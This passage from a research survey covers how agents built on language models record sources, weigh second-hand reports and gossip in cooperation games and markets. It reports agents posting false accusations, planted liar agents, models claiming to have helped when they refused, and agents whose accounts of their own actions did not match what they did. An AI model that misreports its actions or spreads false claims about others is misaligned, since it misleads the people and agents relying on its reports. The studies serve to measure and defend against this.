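A system should record the source of a report when the report arrives, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that each new memory carry the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, and what the agent did to the information, such as summarising it. *Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (2025) adds that a system should keep testimony labelled as testimony along the whole chain of people who passed it on. For an evaluation of a target agent T, the record would need at least the identities of T, the evaluator and the informant, the original wording, and what T did and when.

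Ordinary software should fill in as much of this as it can. It can identify which account sent a message, whereas a language model reading the text may accept a forged "system of record". Zheng and colleagues' system copies messages into memory without using a language model. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) stores original sources separately from the agent's inferences, so that a faulty inference can't alter the sources.

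*An agent should combine the evidence only when it has a decision to make.* The right combination depends on the decision. The buyer at the start of this section might count only its own four purchases before paying T a large deposit, but include Ben's report when choosing where to place a trial order. Waiting also lets the buyer use everything it has learned about its informants in the meantime, but gives it more to read each time. On SocialMemBench, another test of group conversations, models that received the entire conversation did at least as well as those using SpeakerMem-R1, but a model can receive the entire conversation only while it fits into the model's input.

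Before combining reports, the agent should group those that go back to the same observation. A test by Jiao and colleagues suggests that language models can't yet be left to do this unaided. The test gave twelve models sets of web pages about invented subjects, all written in the same neutral style. In one version the pages went back to a single origin, and in the other to two independent ones. The models could see which page cited which.

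| Model | Called the claim established, one origin | Called the claim established, two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Only the first three changed their answers decisively, and newer models may well do better. But if the record includes the links, a few lines of ordinary code can count the origins.

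Labelling second-hand claims with a verdict on their source can keep models from treating weak claims as established. GPT-4o recognised 97 of 100 weakly sourced claims when Jiao and colleagues asked it directly, but when it answered from only its own summary, it called 76 of the 100 established. Attaching its own verdict on the source to the summary reduced this to 3. With correct verdicts from a stronger model, four cheaper models accepted none of 400 weakly sourced claims and all 384 well-sourced ones. The verdict worked equally well as a fixed English sentence or a structured data field, as long as no model reworded it.

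This seems to contradict Kwon's finding that agents often ignore an "unverified" tag. The results probably differ because Jiao and colleagues' models were told how to answer for each kind of source, while Kwon's tag came with no instructions. The label also separated sound claims from weak ones, so the models didn't have to distrust everything. But its usefulness depends on the labeller's judgement. When a weak labeller wrongly marked claims as independently sourced, the models accepted 159 of 164. None of these claims was about another agent's conduct.

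If Ada turns out to have lied, the buyer should withdraw her report and everything that depends on it, but nothing else. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a memory system that does this by recording which memories support which conclusions and decisions. When evidence becomes outdated, the system follows these links instead of searching for similar text. Ben's complaint about T therefore stays in force if he had his own reasons for it, even if it reads almost exactly like Ada's. Outdated memories remain readable as history.

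The links also reduce the need for checking. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent that recorded the basis for each verdict was nearly as safe as one that checked everything, and it made 37 per cent fewer checks. This held only to the extent that the agent had recorded its reasons.

Simply telling a language model to forget Ada's report is risky. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. All the models chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When another candidate should then have won, the models chose correctly 93.1 per cent of the time. When the first candidate also had the highest score and should still have won, they chose correctly only 46.7 per cent of the time, because many dropped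 their original answer along with the reason for it.

Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the second figure to 74.5 per cent. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped much less. A buyer that relied on such a model might hear that Ada had lied about T and decide that T was reliable, even though its own purchases from T had also gone badly. Recalculating the rating from the remaining entries avoids this mistake. The buyer should also warn anyone it passed Ada's report to, which it can do only if it recorded whom it told.

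## Gossip among language-model agents

In most models described so far, agents exchange numbers or fixed statements, but an agent built on a language model can describe another agent in its own words and choose how harsh to be. Two groups of researchers have let such agents gossip and measured how much they cooperated. In one system, nearly all the cooperation depended on gossip, while in the other, it made very little difference.

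### Strangers with a public log

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, present a system called ALIGN, which they test mainly on the donation game with nine agents. A donor who helps loses 1 unit, and the recipient gains 5. Each pair meets only once in 36 rounds, so a recipient can never return the favour. Each agent is the donor four times and the recipient four times.

After each round, the recipient writes a message of fewer than 150 words about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The message goes into a log that all the agents can read. Each agent also has a private memory of the rounds it played. When an agent decides whether to help, it receives its memory and the log in separate parts of its instructions, so it can tell its own experience from what others have written.

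The log is closer to the reviews on a shopping site than to ordinary gossip. The donor can read what the recipient wrote about it, so the target isn't really absent. The author of each message also dealt with the donor directly, so the evaluator and the informant are the same agent.

### When helping pays

Zhu and colleagues work out when selfish agents would help one another under these rules. Suppose all donors help anyone whom nobody has reported for refusing, and all recipients report truthfully. Roles alternate, so an agent that helps pays the cost c, receives the benefit b the next time it plays, then pays c again, and so on. A payoff one turn later is worth γ times as much as a payoff now, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The total is

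−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses loses nothing but gets a bad report, after which nobody helps it, so its total is 0. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if γ ≥ c/b. With a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 5, γ must be at least 0.2. In the main tests, the researchers told agents to use 0.99.

Without gossip, selfish agents always refuse, because nobody else learns what they did. They also refuse if they know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a refusal in the last round, so everyone refuses then. Agents therefore gain nothing by earning a good record in the round before, so they refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

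Even with gossip and patient agents, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If every agent refuses to help regardless of what the log contains, no agent gains by being the only one to help, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium. Only an experiment can show which equilibrium a group of language models will reach.

The theory gives agents little reason to be honest, because a recipient's later payoffs are the same whether it writes the truth or a lie about a donor. Like image scoring, the strategy in the proof is also flawed because it makes no exception for justified refusals.

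### Eight models with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues ran each version of the game five times with each of eight language models from 2024 and 2025. They class four as reasoning models and four as chat models. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip | With gossip and a known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
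| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, although the averages for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

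The last column helps to separate models that respond to the incentive from models that simply tend to help. All the games stopped after 36 rounds, but only the agents in the last column knew this. The others were told that the game would continue indefinitely. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always helped when told the game would continue indefinitely and never when it knew the game would end. GPT-4o mini nearly always helped in both cases.

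Changing the discount factor had a similar effect. At 0.1, helping is not in an agent's interest. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped at this value, while GPT-4o mini always did. Kimi still helped about half the time, so not all the reasoning models followed the theory closely. At 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner calculated the value of cooperating as about 2, which matches the formula.

The agents' instructions gave them some help in working this out. The instructions warned donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message, advised recipients to use the log to judge whether a donor was trustworthy, and explained how to look for an equilibrium. Some weaker models cooperated less without the explanation of equilibria, but Zhu and colleagues found that it was not the main reason for cooperation.

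The warning may have influenced donors more than the messages did. When every donor helps, as with DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, donors can't use the log to tell recipients apart, so gossip works only as a deterrent. Fehr and Sutter's experiment with people showed that being watched can produce much of this effect. Researchers could test whether the content of the gossip matters by keeping the warning but shuffling the names in the log. If donors kept helping, the content would not be the reason.

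Zhu and colleagues also tried a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players decide at the same time whether to help. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner again reached 100 per cent, but Gemini reached only 23 per cent and LLaMA 17 per cent. LLaMA's 94 per cent in the donation game therefore did not predict its behaviour under slightly different rules.

### What the agents wrote

Most models praised donors that had helped. When a donor refused to help in the donation game, the reasoning models mostly criticised it, while the chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. In the prisoner's dilemma, even the reasoning models chose a negative tone after only about 43 per cent of refusals.

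Some messages were false. An agent using Gemini saw Jack refuse to help, then publicly thanked Jack for cooperating. In another game, Jack helped Kate, an agent using Qwen, but Kate then announced that Jack had defected and advised others not to help Jack. Neither agent had anything obvious to gain, so these may have been mistakes rather than lies. Cooperation remained high in many runs despite such messages, but Zhu and colleagues measured cooperation, payoffs and tone, not how often messages misled their readers.

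A truthful message can also mislead. After an agent called Max refused to help Luke, Luke warned the others about "Max's repeated defection, including in this round". Under the rules, Luke had met Max only once, so it could have learned of earlier refusals only from the log. A later reader that has also seen the original complaints may count those refusals twice. The system's record of who wrote each message and when doesn't prevent this, because Luke mixed hearsay into its own report.

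The private memory has a similar weakness. After each round, the two agents involved write a reflection based on everything they know, including the log, and save it in their private memories. A conclusion that an agent drew from gossip can therefore later appear as part of its own record.

### Liars and one-digit reports

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the group could protect itself by adding an agent that always refused to help and never wrote about anyone. The others helped it less and less as complaints about it accumulated. Because it stayed silent, no agent got a bad report for refusing to help it, so the problem of justified refusals did not arise in this test.

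In a harder test, two agents always refused, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the other agents still earned more on average than these two. Zhu and colleagues say that capable agents compared the public reports with their own experience and discounted the false ones.

Under the rules, a donor has never met its recipient before, so it can't check a report about that recipient against its own experience. But it can learn which informants to distrust. If one liar praises the other, the next agent that the second liar refuses to help has good reason to doubt the praise. An agent that reads a false accusation against itself knows immediately that the author is unreliable. Several agents in a group of nine may soon have such evidence, but in a group of thousands, most readers would have none about any particular liar.

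Another version let donors describe their own actions, truthfully or not. Strong reasoning models mostly helped and reported honestly. Weaker models sometimes refused to help but claimed they had, which reduced their own payoffs in the long run.

The researchers also replaced the written messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply if the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when they knew that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than with written messages. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the judgements about acceptable behaviour that words can convey. This is plausible in a game with two equilibria, because a 0 only reports what happened, while a written message that condemns Max and urges others to refuse it also helps the group settle on a response.

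### Reviews in a small market

Zhu and colleagues also tested ALIGN in a market with six buyers and six sellers, where no buyer dealt with the same seller twice. High-quality products cost the seller more to make. Buyers could order a customised product, a standard one, or nothing. A customised product gained the buyer 3 units if its quality was high and nothing if it was low. A standard one was safer, with a gain of 2 or 1. When gossip was allowed, buyers published a review after each purchase.

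| Model | High-quality products, without reviews | With reviews | Customised orders, without reviews | With reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 11% | 99% | 8% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 82% | 83% | 27% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2 | 26% | 99% | 15% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

These results separate two possible effects of gossip: making sellers behave better and making buyers more willing to take a risk. With o4-mini, reviews hardly changed product quality, but buyers ordered customised products far more often. The buyers may have learned from the reviews that sellers were good, or they may have felt safer because sellers were being reviewed. With Kimi, sellers improved greatly, but buyers still usually chose the safer option.

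GPT-4o mini did poorly here, although it had helped in 99 per cent of rounds in the donation game. With or without reviews, its sellers nearly always made low-quality products and its buyers avoided customised ones.

### One record for encounters and gossip

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a system called RepuNet, in which agents can meet repeatedly and choose their partners. Each agent keeps one record for every peer it has met or heard about. The record contains a short description, along with numbers for five levels from "very bad" to "very good", as in Repage.

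Repage keeps the evidence behind an evaluation, whereas RepuNet overwrites the evaluation with each update. After an encounter with a peer or gossip about it, the language model receives the agent's current record of that peer, along with the gossip or an account of the encounter, and writes a new record. The next update starts from this new record, which is in effect a merged rating with a description attached.

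The listener keeps a summary of the gossip, along with the names of the target and the gossiper and a credibility rating on a five-point scale. But the updating process has no step for removing the gossip's influence from the record if the gossiper later turns out to have lied.

The credibility rating is also weak protection. It depends partly on the gossiper's general reputation, rather than a separate rating of the gossiper as an informant, and partly on how often the listener has rated earlier gossip as not credible. Those earlier ratings were judgements too, so a listener that has believed many false stories will be more likely to believe the next one.

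Ren and colleagues used 20 agents in three scenarios. In the first, pairs played the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, residents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, who could keep or break an agreement about sharing the proceeds. They described half of the agents as self-interested and the rest as altruistic or public-spirited. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4o mini, then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

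| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Records without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without records | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The percentages are cooperation rates in the last five rounds. Removing gossip lowered them by two to four points, about as much as the results varied between runs, while removing the records lowered them far more.

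Gossip did seem to help when agents had no records. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 46 per cent with gossip alone and 9 per cent without gossip or records. The gap was about ten percentage points in the other two scenarios. These gains are uncertain because results with gossip alone varied widely, especially in the investment scenario. Still, they suggest gossip was largely redundant in the full system because agents could learn enough from their own encounters.

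### Mostly favourable gossip

In the energy scenario, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, and the more often others talked about an agent, the better its reputation was. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, which they describe as more negative. Their instructions to the agents may have contributed to the positive tone, since these presented sharing one's view with a friend as effective and constructive. The descriptions given to half of the agents also emphasised care for the community. The models' usual politeness could be another reason, as ALIGN's chat models also tended to comment neutrally on refusals.

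In RepuNet, only critical gossip could directly change who met whom. An agent could drop an existing partner after hearing criticism, but it could not form a link with a stranger it had heard praised until the two had met. Critical gossip was rare in the energy scenario.

### Why gossip mattered in one system and hardly in the other

ALIGN and RepuNet differ most clearly in how much agents could learn for themselves. In ALIGN's donation game, agents never met the same partner twice, so they had no first-hand evidence about their next partner. In RepuNet, agents could remember and avoid partners that had exploited them. If 20 agents are paired at random in every round, each has a 66 per cent chance after 20 rounds of having already met its next partner. With 1,000 agents, the chance would be about 2 per cent, so gossip might matter much more in a larger version of RepuNet.

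Agents that can choose their partners have even less need for gossip, because an agent that has found a few reliable partners can stay with them and needn't know much about anyone else. Cooperation was already between 81 and 96 per cent without gossip, which also left little room for improvement.

The agents' instructions also differed. All of ALIGN's agents were told to maximise their own payoff, and those in the version with gossip knew that every decision would produce a public message. Half of RepuNet's agents had descriptions that encouraged cooperation from the start, but the descriptions alone were not enough to sustain cooperation.

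GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma in both studies. Without gossip, it cooperated 91 per cent of the time in Zhu and colleagues' version, which had no announced end, although its instructions described it as self-interested. In Ren and colleagues' version, with neither gossip nor records, it cooperated 9 per cent of the time, although half of the agents were supposed to be altruistic. The payoffs, memories and wording all differed, so it is hard to say which caused the gap. Comparing the effects of gossip across the two systems is risky when their results differ this much without it. A better test would run RepuNet with agents that never meet twice and ALIGN with agents that meet repeatedly.

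Neither study measures how accurate agents' beliefs become through gossip. Ren and colleagues did find that agents that cooperated more had better reputations, so the records reflected behaviour to some extent. But the records drew on both encounters and gossip, and the researchers did not test whether gossip made them more accurate or less.

The studies also leave out most of what makes second-hand information unreliable. In both, gossip normally starts with an agent that has just dealt with the target. Neither follows a report through several retellings, although language models tend to distort a text when they retell it repeatedly. A simple test would be to tell one agent that T was late with seven out of ten urgent orders, pass the story through five others, and ask the last one how often T was late, with what kind of order, and who had observed it. Adding a second chain from the same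 first agent would show whether a listener who hears both versions mistakes them for independent evidence.

Ren and colleagues repeated their first scenario with Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cooperation reached 95 per cent with both. But these models, like those in ALIGN, date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be better both at keeping track of sources and at inventing convincing accusations.

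### Agents in less scripted settings

Gossip can be useful only if agents pay attention to it, which the games ensured by putting it directly into the agents' instructions. *Superminds Test* (2026) studied an online society of agents that could choose what to read and answer. The researchers posted 103 elementary maths problems, with the information needed for each spread over several comments. No outside agent commented on 93 of them. The other ten received 17 comments, of which 11 solved the problem and only one gave a wrong answer.

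The agents could usually combine information from others when they tried, but they seldom tried. In discussions of harder problems, only 9 per cent of comments contained substantive reasoning. If agents treat accusations the same way, a false accusation could go unchallenged on such a site, though the same lack of interest might also keep it from spreading.

Agents that try to check a claim may choose a poor method. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that suspected someone had taken over an account on the chat service Discord. They appeared to resist the manipulation, but they had checked their suspicion by asking the same account to confirm that it was safe. An impostor would have given the same answer as the real owner. Two agents also confirmed each other's flawed reasoning without any new evidence.

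In the same study, some agents' reports of their own actions did not match what they had done, so gossip can be false from the start. If T's supplier records a delivery that never happened, an informant can repeat the record word for word, name its author and still spread a falsehood. The buyer would at least know from the provenance which supplier to question.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that agents can work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but have more trouble treating one another as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals. Gossip requires them to treat one another as peers. A buyer that treats Ada's report as a tool's output has no reason to consider whether she competes with T or who told her the story.

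*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, in which four agents played the building and survival game together. One second after burning to death, an agent named janesick reported coming back with twelve units of blaze powder, a crafting ingredient. A teammate, gyldenia, pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The agents had general instructions to report honestly and keep notes in a shared memory, but the researchers had not told them how to work together.

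Useful information also spread well in this team. Nineteen minutes into the game, gyldenia warned the others about a fault in how their software handled crafting and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later used a small piece of code with the solution, which appeared in 655 of their programs. An agent can test whether code works, which it usually can't do with a story about someone's character. The four agents also had a common goal and little reason to deceive one another. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how such agents would handle a competitor's complaint about T.
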